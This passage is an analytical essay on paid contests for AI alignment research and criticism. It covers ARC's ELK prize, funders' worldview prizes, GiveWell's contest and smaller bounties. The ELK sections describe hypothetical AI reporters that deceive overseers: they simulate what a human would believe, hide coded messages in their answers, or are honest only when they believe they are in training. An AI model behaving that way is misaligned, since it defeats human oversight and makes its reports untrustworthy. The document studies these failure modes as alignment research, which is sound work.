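Suppose a thief steals the diamond and raises a screen that shows a film of it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about 1/500 of a second, which fits between two frames of a very fast camera. The footage shows the screen going up in the first nine attempts but nothing unusual in the tenth.

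The diamond is missing every time, so the direct translator answers "no" ten times. The human simulator answers "no" nine times and then "yes", although the world has hardly changed between the ninth attempt and the tenth. The proposal is to penalise a reporter for such jumps. If *z* is the predictor's internal state and R(*z*) is the probability the reporter gives that the diamond is there, one version of the penalty is

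penalty = average of |R(*z*₁) − R(*z*₂)| over pairs of states *z*₁ and *z*₂ that are close together

For both the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator gives a probability near 0, so its penalty is almost zero. The human simulator's probability goes from 0 to 1, so it gets the maximum penalty. If the predictor's states are close whenever the real situations are close, training with this penalty should favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

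ARC's counterexample challenges that condition. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, in which a tiny change of wording can greatly change the meaning. One state might contain "the diamond is not in the thief's bag" and another "the diamond is in the thief's bag", while the camera shows a diamond in both. The two states differ by one word, but the direct translator has to change its answer from "yes" to "no", so it incurs the maximum penalty. The human simulator answers from the footage, says "yes" both times and incurs no penalty, so the penalty now favors the wrong reporter.

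A builder could respond by forcing the predictor to represent the world in a smoother form, for example one in which small changes in the state lead only to small changes a moment later. ARC doubted that such a form always exists. Even if it does, small differences in the real world sometimes quickly lead to large ones. A ball with barely enough speed to get over a hill rolls down the far side, while a slightly slower one rolls back, so a few seconds later they are far apart. A rule that penalizes all abrupt changes would also penalize an accurate description of the ball.

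ARC added that it had neither seen nor found a definition of smoothness that avoids these problems, but it did not prove that none exists. In 2018 Christiano had asked his critics to show that the plausible repairs systematically fail, and here ARC met that standard only for the repairs it had tried. The exchange was still useful because it showed that reviving the idea requires a measure of closeness that works even for a predictor that stores sentences.

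### Deciding when a counterexample is new

The awards depended heavily on ARC's judgement, as the most popular idea among the winners shows. That idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest answer about the theft gives the second AI information it can use, whereas the human simulator only repeats what a person would conclude from the footage.

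The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to use a code. It could mean one thing by "Yes, it is there" and another by "It is there, yes", and so pass on useful information while giving a false answer. ARC thought such opportunities were essentially always present, so it gave proposals that this trick defeated only an honourable mention of $1,000.

Other entrants blocked the trick, for example by allowing only a few answers and requiring answers to different questions to agree. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that describes a false but coherent world and hides its message in details that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded these proposals full prizes. ARC's judgment about whether an assumption was new could therefore change an entrant's prize by at least $4,000.

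One borderline family of proposals limited how much of the predictor's state the reporter could use. ARC's counterexample to these had the same structure as one it had already published but was not technically the same, and ARC admitted that it was unclear whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of them had other components that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide.

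ARC said that its judging standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes", which it had no time to correct. In the public discussion of the results, one entrant argued that no published counterexample broke a proposal for which ARC had given only an honourable mention. The ARC researcher who replied admitted misremembering the proposal, and later realised that they had been looking at a different entry by the same person. The entrant's objection led the researcher to reread the right entry, which they found more promising than related ideas. The researcher also sketched a possible counterexample that was "not yet a formal description". Under the contest rules, the proposal was worth at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it.

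### What entrants earned

ARC judged the proposals it received before 14 January separately and announced the awards in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It reported eight winners, but the list of paid awards names seven people, one of them only as "P".

| | First round | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30, from 25 people | 197 |
| Awards | $70,000 to eight people | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 mentions of $1,000 |
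| Total paid | $70,000 | $274,000 |
| Mean per proposal | $2,333 | $1,391 |

Over the whole contest, 28% of proposals earned something and 16% earned a full prize, which averaged about $7,800. Nobody received the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a promising new proposal. The contest drew almost five times as many entries as the busiest round of the AI Alignment Prize. The larger sums, the precise task, the published list of known objections and the promise of feedback may each explain the difference, but a single contest is not enough to separate their effects.

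Holden Karnofsky estimated that he spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report and thinking about the problem, and another 10 to 15 on his proposals. ARC would have paid him $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board. If a proposal took 20 to 30 hours, the mean of $1,391 per proposal would come to about $46 to $70 an hour. Karnofsky's hours covered more than one proposal, so the rate for someone like him could be roughly twice that.

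These figures are very rough because they combine an average over all entries with one person's guess. Karnofsky had little technical training, but he had often discussed alignment with Christiano, which few outsiders could do. Another reader needed only about five hours to get to know the report and one hour to write a proposal with its own counterexample. Because 72% of proposals earned nothing, most entrants earned far less than the mean. An entrant with 30 hours to spare would have had to like the problem or expect to do better than average. Karnofsky liked it and said that much of the time felt like leisure.

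ARC also had to spend time judging the proposals. It did not say how long this took, but if reading a proposal, finding the flaw and answering the entrant took two hours, 197 proposals would have taken one person almost ten weeks of full-time work. Two hours is a low estimate for a proposal that needs a new counterexample.

### Many versions of the same idea

Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their number and quality surprised it. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. In the results, ARC sorted the winners into families that each share a strategy and a counterexample. Of the 28 people or teams it names there, 16, including Karnofsky, are in the family that uses a second AI. If ARC paid each of the other 15 the minimum of $5,000, it spent $75,000 on versions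 of this idea.

The terms encouraged such duplication. Every entry that cleared the bar would earn $5,000, so a competent version of a popular idea was a safer choice than something strange. If there had been only one prize, entrants would have had a reason to avoid ideas that everyone else would try. The $50,000 prize gave them some reason to try something unusual, but only a very confident entrant would count on winning it. Entrants also had no reason to consider how many similar proposals ARC would have to read.

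ARC had anticipated part of the problem and reserved the right to post a common idea together with a counterexample, which later entries would have to handle. That would have saved money and let people build on one another's work, but someone who had spent two weeks on an idea could have lost the prize to a person who sent the same idea a day earlier. When ARC announced the first winners, it said it would publish summaries of their proposals and the counterexamples only after the final deadline, so entrants in the second half did not know what had worked.

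Entrants working separately repeatedly proposed approaches that ARC had already considered, which suggests that ARC had not overlooked many obvious ones. However, the entrants had all read the same report, with its worked examples and suggested approaches, and the contest terms included advice to look inside the model instead of relying on better training data. People who had never read the report might have tried other things, so the agreement among entrants is weaker evidence than agreement among 197 independent attempts would be.

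ARC also had a good reply to the complaint that it had paid for ideas it already knew, because new ideas were not its only aim. It had said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it invited "dumb questions". Duplicate ideas do little harm when the aim is teaching. Karnofsky was not excited about his proposals as steps towards aligned AI, but he came to understand the problem, which had been his main goal.

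The contest may have helped with recruitment too. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one first-round proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He later joined ARC and was its vice-president of research by August 2026. This does not show that the contest led to his job, since someone who can win such a prize is likely to be a good candidate anyway. Another winner, Thane Ruthenis, later published the 2025 *Research Agenda* and offered bounties on it. Other winners, such as Abram Demski, were already established in the field. ARC did not report in its results how many newcomers stayed, so it is difficult to compare the value of the teaching with its cost.

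### ARC's work on the problem since 2022

In their original report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Mark Xu, a co-author, still thought this was realistic after the contest. He wrote that ARC had worked on ELK for about nine months and had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

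ARC next tried to formalise the presumption of independence, which means estimating a result by treating its causes as unrelated until one finds a reason to think otherwise. It described its paper on the subject as addressing an open problem central to its approach to ELK. ARC was now looking for a general way to explain what a network does. None of the families of contest proposals had taken this approach; most had instead tried to define a penalty or reward that would pick out the honest reporter.

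The agenda changed again in 2025. An ARC researcher explains in *Competing with sampling* that the group adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. A visitor who had found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments described the same shift in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). The change also made older criticism less relevant. A member of the group writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that David Matolcsi's spring 2025 posts on the agenda's obstacles omit much of what is now central to it.

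Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he plans to find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions. This is still close to the problem of the diamond. If researchers could explain why a model's answers are accurate in training, they might discover that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, and so predict when it will stop.

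Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He considers the first assumption very likely and the second less likely than not. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He does not mention the contest or any of its entries in his account of the plan.

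The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants try to find better ways to estimate the outputs of simple neural networks with random weights. In principle, a judge can check an estimate by running the network many times, without having to decide whether a counterexample is new.

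## Contests for criticism of funders' views and of alignment plans, 2022–2023

In 2022 and 2023, several grant-makers paid for criticism of the beliefs behind their own grants. A funder that is wrong about AI can waste far more money than a researcher with a mistaken plan, so it has reason to pay more to be corrected.

### The Future Fund's prices for a change of mind

The Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the largest offer. In September 2022, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought it quite possible that AI was a distraction, that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. So they published probabilities for three propositions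 and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of those probabilities to a stated threshold.

One proposition was that if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, people will lose control of AI, and humanity will die out or lose much of its potential as a result. The fund put the chance of this at 15%. It defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

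| The fund's probability after reading the analysis | Prize |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1,500,000 |
| 7% | $500,000 |
| 15% (the starting point) | None |
| 35% | $500,000 |
| Above 75% | $1,500,000 |

The two directions were not equally hard. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a proposition by a number that measures its strength:

odds afterwards = odds before × strength of the evidence

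A critic who thought the fund too relaxed had to supply evidence that tripled the odds, from about 0.18 (a probability of 15%) to about 0.54 (35%). A critic who thought it too worried had to divide the odds by only 2.3 to reach 7%. For the $1.5 million prizes, the odds had to rise by a factor of 17 or fall by a factor of 5.7. Nobody can measure the strength of an essay this exactly, but the more pessimistic critic clearly had the harder task for the same money.

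Under these thresholds, an essay could also have nearly halved the fund's estimate, from 15% to 8%, without earning a guaranteed $500,000. The fund chose wide gaps because large changes are easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for grants. It also promised smaller prizes of $15,000 to $200,000, including one for the best critique of its position even if no probability crossed a threshold. An entrant wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* that the smaller prizes were the more realistic incentive, since a shift worth $1.5 million had always seemed quite unlikely.

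The change-of-mind standard was less objective than its numbers made it look, because the probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and no entrant could check whether they had changed. He defined them as the odds at which he would be equally willing to bet on either side, but the terms gave critics no way to make him place such a bet.

Critics also could not tell from the numbers why Beckstead held them. Habryka, a commenter who had begun writing a case for a higher risk, felt most stuck because he did not know the fund's cruxes, the beliefs that would change its conclusion if they changed. Beckstead pointed him to a report by Joe Carlsmith that breaks the risk into a chain of premises and gives a probability for each. Beckstead would probably change his view if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower.

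Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why earlier criticism had failed. Open Philanthropy, another large grant-maker, had already commissioned expert reviews of several reports that Beckstead relied on. One report considered whether AI might make the world economy grow by 30% a year, and an economist who reviewed it put the probability at "Like 0% low". Tom Davidson, the report's author, replied that he had answered every review and that the reviews were more positive overall than the quotations suggested. This was a fair defence of his conduct, but potential entrants still had to guess what kind of argument would succeed where a professional economist's had not.

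The fund judged the contest itself because it wanted to improve its own probabilities. But it recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so it arranged for a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The company Good Judgment would select them. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay at least $200,000. This was a real check, though the fund could still save $300,000 at the critic's expense by disagreeing. The panel would also see only entries that forum readers had voted up or that someone had nominated.

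### The sponsor goes bankrupt

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, seven weeks after the prize announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Beckstead then added a personal note to the prize announcement, saying he thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would pay the prizes and advising entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

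One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had set aside another five. Besides the usual risk of winning nothing, entrants faced the risk that their sponsor would fail. A sponsor can remove that risk by depositing the prize money with a third party before the contest opens. Because of the bankruptcy, nobody found out whether a seven-figure prize would attract an argument strong enough to change the fund's views.

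### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. It wanted new considerations that could affect its views on when AI would transform the world and how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 submissions and awarded six of them a total of $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Fewer than one in twenty entries won a prize, compared with more than a quarter in ARC's contest the year before.

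Judging by their titles, at least four of the six winning entries argued that AI would arrive later or be safer than people worried about it tend to think. The judges were evidently willing to reward arguments against a concern that Open Philanthropy spent heavily on.

One of the two top entries, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, used interest rates to argue that investors did not expect such AI within thirty years. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. If either prospect were close, they would save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

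*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Take ρ as 1% and θ as 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, *r* is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, it rises to 31%. If they instead expect ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it is 8%. Real long-term rates were low when the three economists wrote, so either investors did not expect such AI or they were badly mispricing long loans.

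The argument relies on investors' beliefs, so its strength depends on how much thought they had given to AI. It also assumes that investors who disagree with the market can profit by betting against it. Someone who expects extinction could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, but few individuals can borrow for thirty years at a government's rate. Even so, the argument gives a funder good reason to ask why it should know better than people who lose money when they are wrong.

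Open Philanthropy warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. They sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected, and the organisation could imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. It did not report any change in its own views when it announced the results. The results therefore show which entries the judges thought worth reading, but not whether any of them affected a grant.

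Open Philanthropy called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview," although it was not a contest entry. The Forecasting Research Institute had run the tournament from June to October 2022, before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy paid the institute a separate $75,000, more than any contest winner received. It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later research, so the $75,000 was more recognition than incentive.

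### Effective altruists invite criticism of themselves

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. In June 2022, three organisers posted *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022), which invited criticism of the movement's theory or work in any form, from a fact-check to a philosophical critique. At least two panellists voted on each of the 341 entries. The organisers had planned to pay $100,000 but paid $120,000, shared among 31 entries.

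Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped to run the AI Alignment Prize, argued in his entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), that the organisers' announcement invited only criticism they could accept. He praised the main question for judges, which was how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. But he objected to the list of virtues that followed, which included being constructive, focused and aware of existing replies. He reasoned that if the aim was to change minds, judges should reward entries that did so and treat the virtues as advice on how to do it. If judges also looked for the virtues separately, he argued, they would mark down an essay that had changed their minds in the wrong style.

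Mowshowitz objected most to "constructive". The organisers said it was fine to point out a problem but better to suggest a concrete improvement. He read this as a familiar way of silencing people who can see that something is broken but do not know how to fix it. A red team attacks a plan to find where it fails, and repairing the plan is a separate job. He also listed 21 assumptions he thought the contest took for granted, from utilitarianism to the value of recruiting more effective altruists.

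His evidence was a close reading of the wording and his own reaction to it. He was highly confident in the overall conclusion, but said he might change his mind if he learned that other people read such passages differently. Some of the wording does suggest otherwise. The organisers invited philosophical critiques, and one of the three top awards, for $20,000, went to a proposal to rebuild a central part of the ethics of future populations.

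The judges gave Mowshowitz $1,000. They liked his list of assumptions as a starting point for discussion, but found the essay long and a bit convoluted, with few recommendations that many effective altruists could act on. Many judges also disagreed with his claims about criticism. For other entries, judges with a conflict of interest had withdrawn. The organisers admitted that every judge had a conflict of interest over this essay, and at least one judge withdrew.

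Their comments on other winners partly support him. Being unconstructive evidently counted against an entry but did not rule it out. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which compares the computing power it would need with that used by brains and by evolution. Among other objections, Lin pointed out that nobody knew how to specify a set of possible programs that contained a successful one and was small enough to search. The judges thought this point was centrally important, but wished Lin had done more to help people who have to make decisions without a better forecast. They considered Michael Nielsen's critique of the whole movement weaker because he offered no alternative, but still gave him $5,000.

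One panellist suggested a more innocent explanation for any shortage of entries that were both fundamental and practical. Challenging a movement's foundations takes a lot of work, and deriving clear actions from the challenge takes a lot more, so few people do both. This is plausible, and it also means that judges who want both will tend to favour criticism of smaller targets, even if they don't intend to.

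Another entry argued that effective altruists had failed to acknowledge the conflicts of interest that came with donations from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. It won nothing, although one panellist listed it among the entries worth reading and called dependence on a few donors an important risk. FTX collapsed the month after the organisers announced the winners. The entry was about incentives and did not predict a bankruptcy, and it is easy in hindsight to pick the one relevant warning out of 341 entries. Still, the organisers had ranked at least 31 entries above a criticism of something that soon did the movement great harm.

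### When the target is the judge

A judge whose own views are the target can distort a contest even when judging honestly, because critics who want to win study what the judge likes. The Future Fund told entrants that it liked valid arguments from clearly stated premises, explicit probabilities and charitable treatment of opponents. These preferences are sensible, but they suit people who already write like the fund's staff. An expert who thinks it is meaningless to assign a probability to the end of humanity has to argue in a form she rejects or not enter.

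Some objections did not fit the Future Fund's question. One commenter listed several that entrants would probably consider out of scope, such as that nobody can do much about the risk, or that another danger is more urgent. If the fund believed that a $100 million programme would cut the risk from 15% to 14%, and a critic proved that it would only cut it to 14.99%, the programme would be a hundred times less worthwhile. But the risk without the programme would still be 15%, so no probability in the table would change and the critic would not qualify for the $500,000. The fund might have given such an essay one of its smaller prizes, at its discretion.

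Objections like these can matter most because they undermine everything built on a shared premise. They are also the hardest for an insider to accept, since doing so means giving up more than accepting a correction to a spreadsheet does. The philosopher David Thorstad asked the Future Fund to add judges who were less worried about AI, because people often find it hard to evaluate views very different from their own. Nielsen went further and proposed that the effective altruism contest have a second panel of the movement's opponents.

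The best argument for letting the targets of criticism judge it is that only the owner of a plan knows what would change it. An outsider may admire an objection that the owner dealt with years ago, or miss a small one that would change a decision. Mowshowitz accepted this argument, although he disliked the all-insider panel. He wrote that if the contest really pays for changed minds, a judge from outside the movement cannot tell whether an insider's mind has changed. In his view, insider judges become a serious problem when they start to reward qualities other than changing minds.

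But this argument only requires the owner to report what changed. Someone else can decide whether an objection is sound and who gets the money, as neutral arbiters do for some bounties on published science. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have filled this role in part. However, an owner who has not accepted an outsider's verdict may ignore it. Two smaller programmes of the same period illustrate these trade-offs. In one, the target of the criticism judged it, and anyone could recalculate the model in question. In the other, the owners of the plans did not take part in the judging.

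### What GiveWell changed in its model

GiveWell recommends charities based on estimates of how much good they do per dollar, and it publishes the spreadsheets behind the estimates. In September 2022 it announced the Change Our Mind Contest, asking for changes that could materially affect the results. It paid all 49 qualifying entries, awarding two prizes of $20,000, eight of $5,000 and 39 of $500. Any entry that met the published requirements was guaranteed at least $500, whatever the judges thought of its conclusion.

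One researcher read all the entries, split them into 100 suggestions and recorded whether GiveWell planned more work on each. GiveWell also published its initial replies to the two top entries. In one of these, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed six changes to GiveWell's analysis of programmes that chlorinate drinking water. GiveWell thought they had probably found a small error, planned to consider another of their proposals in more depth, and declined to include a trial whose results it found implausible. Overall, it expected its estimate for one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, to change by very roughly 5% to 10%.

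The other top entry, by Noah Haber, was about a bias in how GiveWell chose between programmes. Suppose programme A is known to do 10 units of good per dollar, while programme B does 8 but is estimated at 5 half the time and 11 the other half. A funder who picks the higher estimate will choose B only when B is overestimated, and will then get 8 units per dollar instead of 10. Haber proposed modelling the uncertainty in every important number. GiveWell agreed that the problem deserved attention but worried that the full remedy would make its models harder to understand. The EA Forum's index page, *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*, later listed a post on how GiveWell planned to approach uncertainty in its models.

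The largest change that GiveWell quantified came from a critique that predated the contest and helped inspire it. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute questioned GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell assumed that treatment would raise children's later earnings by a constant amount in every year of their working lives, while the critics thought the gain would fade. For example, a gain of $10 a year for forty years adds up to $400, but if the gain shrinks by 5% a year, the total is about $174.

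*Four prize-winning posts from 2022* reports the Happier Lives Institute's calculation that the total economic benefit was 60% lower than in GiveWell's model. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and guessed that this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the institute clearly thought the flaw was more serious than GiveWell did. Both sides worked from explicit assumptions, so a reader can find the one on which they differ, which was not possible with Beckstead's 15%.

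GiveWell called the contest its most successful attempt so far to get criticism from the public. Before it had finished checking the suggestions, it expected the entries to shift money between programmes but not to add or remove any recommended charity. The criticism that GiveWell credited with the clearest effect was not a response to its offer. The same was true of the forecasting tournament and of Wei Dai's early comment on Christiano's scheme. People with the strongest objections may tend to publish them anyway, but these are only three cases, all described by the sponsors.

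### Critique-a-thons without the plans' owners

Kabir Kumar's website AI-Plans.com collected published alignment plans, and users added critiques, each labelled a strength or a vulnerability. In 2023 Kumar also organised short contests called critique-a-thons. The owners of the plans did not have to consent to the criticism, pay for it or judge it.

The first AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon ran for ten days in August. Kumar described the terms in *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $300 Prize Fund Proposal*, an application on Manifund, a website that funds small projects. The prize fund was $500, with $200 for the winner and smaller sums for four others. Participants first listed ways in which alignment plans can fail, then matched those failures to particular plans and gave their confidence in each match as a percentage. They then argued in pairs, one attacking the claimed flaw and the other defending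 it, and swapped sides afterward.

The swap was a good way to handle uneven knowledge among participants. A beginner who lost the first round to an expert could use the expert's points in the second and see how the expert answered them. The swap also applied the builder-and-breaker game to the criticism itself, so participants could rule out weak objections before a judge had to read them. Participants produced more than 40 critiques and refined them to 11 finalists.

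Judges were harder to find than critics. The main outside judge was Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. After the event, Kumar was still seeking volunteers to assess the 11 finalists (*Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*). He had already suggested that any extra money might be better spent on paying judges than on larger prizes. The first prize fund came to about $12 per critique, which would not have bought much expert time.

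A second round in September offered $1,000 and drew more than 70 submissions, according to *AI-Plans.com*, a later application on Manifund. Kumar also said there that judges saw entries without names. For the third round in December, *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* announced better-known judges, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ramana Kumar of Google DeepMind. The prizes again totaled $1,000, but $200 was for the people who added the most critiques, not counting any that other users had voted below zero. A participant in an earlier round, who had also helped the site, commented that engagement had been very low and that newcomers could make "some easy money". Engagement could have been low even with 70 submissions if a few people wrote most of them.

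The site's ranking of plans could also give too much weight to the number of critiques. Users voted on the critiques, and the site then calculated

score of a plan = total votes for its strengths − total votes for its vulnerabilities

If neither has any listed strengths, a plan with one fatal flaw that has ten votes scores −10, and a plan with six minor flaws that have three votes each scores −18, so the fatally flawed plan ranks higher. New plans started at the top, so a plan could also rank well because nobody had examined it yet.

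An author could choose critiques to address and post a new version of the plan. In another Manifund application, also titled *AI-Plans.com*, the team wrote that the early site had been useful to several alignment researchers, and Kumar reported enthusiasm from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. None of these applications names a researcher who answered a winning critique or revised a plan because of one. The plans' owners had not asked for the criticism, and a critic could win the top prize without any of them reading the critique.

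## Why an offer may draw few critics, and what an unclaimed bounty shows

### An offer with no takers

Kumar's critics wrote about plans whose owners had not asked for criticism. People who do ask for it, and offer money, sometimes get no response. In June 2022 a computer security specialist who writes as elspood published *Security Mindset*, an essay on what alignment researchers could learn from two decades of software failures. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that he was offering $1,000 to anyone who changed his view and had "0 takers". He was almost certainly John Maxwell, whose LessWrong profile has an offer in nearly the same words.

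In the profile, Maxwell promises up to $1,000 for changing his mind about something he considers important. A critic first sends him a message describing the disagreement, and he replies with the amount he would pay. The critic then knows the amount before writing out the argument, which was not possible under Marta's second draft. But the critic has to message a stranger to learn the amount, and Maxwell warns in a later note that he seldom logs in and may answer slowly.

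He had also tried to get criticism for free by posting summaries of how he would solve some part of alignment, hoping that someone would point out a flaw. Sometimes he already knew of a flaw and how to fix it, but kept quiet so that readers would have something to find. Readers often didn't mention it. He began posting much less, partly because looking for flaws himself seemed more efficient, although he would have expected other people to be better at it.

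Maxwell attributed the shortage of critics to status. Whoever solves alignment will be admired for it, which gives builders a reason to work but also a reason to overlook weak points in their ideas. Breakers can't expect the same admiration. They annoy people, and breaking a proposal doesn't show talent, because most proposals are supposedly easy to break. He found it especially hard to get anyone to describe a failure in detail instead of just saying that the idea wouldn't work. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the exception. Yudkowsky has staked his reputation on alignment being very hard, so he gains status when he shows that a proposal fails.

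A commenter with a background in security replied that Yudkowsky's own career counts against the theory, because he built much of his reputation by breaking other people's ideas. Computer security has many people who are admired for finding flaws, and some bug bounty programmes publish leaderboards, so repeated success earns a public record as well as money. A one-off offer from an individual provides no such record. The commenter suggested asking a company that already runs software bounties to add design reviews and pay for each flaw found.

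Another reader gave a simpler explanation, saying they had not known about the $1,000 and rarely looked at profile pages. Maxwell conceded the point, adding that he had posted little since putting the offer on his profile and had hoped that people reading his old posts would find it.

Poor visibility could explain the lack of takers without any theory of status. It does not explain why people who read his flawed proposals did not point out the flaws. They may have feared annoying him, but they may also have been busy or bored. One participant who had found it just as hard to recruit critics raised the possibility of a swap, in which two people criticize each other's ideas. This would require no money, but people who only like finding flaws would have no ideas of their own to exchange.

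### What a critic can expect to earn

A critic who does see an offer can work out whether it is worth her time:

expected gain = chance of being paid × payment − hours spent × value of an hour

The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | $50 award | $3,000 award |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being paid | 10% | 5% |
| Hours spent | 2 | 10 |
| Expected payment | $5 | $150 |
| Expected payment per hour | $2.50 | $15 |
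| Expected gain if her hour is worth $10 | −$15 | +$50 |
| Expected gain if her hour is worth $50 | −$95 | −$350 |

For a critic whose hour is worth $50, the larger award is the worse deal because it takes eight more hours. She would break even on it with a one-in-six chance of winning. She would lose money on the $50 award even if she were certain to win, because it takes two hours of her time, worth $100. ARC's contest, which paid a mean of $1,391 per proposal, was far more generous than either example. Ruthenis's awards of $5 to $100 are closer to the small one.

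The result changes if the critic can stop early. Suppose she spends two hours on the agenda behind the $3,000 award and sees a promising line of attack a quarter of the time. She spends the other eight hours only if she sees one, and then has a 20% chance of winning. Her overall chance is still 5%, but she now spends four hours on average and expects $37.50 an hour. A sponsor can therefore raise critics' expected hourly pay without spending more on prizes by writing a summary that lets them judge quickly whether they have anything to say.

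The formula leaves out recognition, enjoyment and the social drawback that Maxwell described. A critic who sees a 1% chance that an annoyed sponsor will later turn her down for a $10,000 grant should subtract $100, which is twenty times her expected payment from the small award. She can avoid that risk by submitting anonymously, but then she gets no recognition.

The sponsor has costs too:

cost of triage = number of submissions × reading time × value of an hour

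If one submission in ten earns $50, and each takes half an hour to read and answer, the sponsor spends five hours for every award. At $50 an hour, that is $250, five times the award. Doubling the award to $100 would raise the sponsor's total cost per accepted criticism by only a sixth, from $300 to $350, while doubling a critic's expected payment from $5 to $10 per submission. This assumes the extra money does not attract weaker entries. If it attracts so many that only one submission in twenty succeeds, the expected payment falls back to $5 and the sponsor's cost rises to $600.

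### Experiments on small payments

A small payment might also put people off. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test similar to a university admission exam. Every student received 60 shekels for attending, and three of the four groups of 40 also earned money for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Mean number correct |
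|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In their other experiment, pairs of teenagers went from door to door collecting for charity, with 30 pairs in each group. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who could keep an amount equal to 1% of their collection brought in 154, and pairs promised 10% brought in 219.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that payment changes how people see a task. Without money, a student may treat a test as a challenge, or a collection as a good deed. Once money is offered, people compare it with the effort, and a tiny payment makes the effort look foolish. Much of the drop in test scores came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the students offered 0.1 shekel got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the unpaid students. Without these students, the means were 30.7 for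 the paid group and 33.1 for the unpaid group. A reader who finds an award insulting can likewise ignore the bounty.

Sponsors may not anticipate this. Gneezy and Rustichini told another 53 students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and let them offer the partner a tenth of that as an incentive. Forty-six did, although students paid at that rate did worse than unpaid ones.

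The evidence that small payments do harm is weak. If pay made no difference, chance would still produce gaps as large as those between no pay and tiny pay about 9% of the time in the test and 10% in the collection. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared 18 ways of motivating people and found that a very low rate of pay did not reduce effort. That study was much larger, with almost 10,000 people and about 550 in each group, according to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018). But its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money, so they may have had little unpaid enthusiasm to lose. Readers who would criticise an alignment agenda for free are perhaps more like the teenagers collecting for charity.

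Larger payments can also displace other motives. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives*, found signs of this among paid workers with strong financial incentives, though a minority reported becoming more motivated. Strong incentives still usually raise output, so a sponsor who offers thousands of dollars has less reason to worry than one who offers $5.

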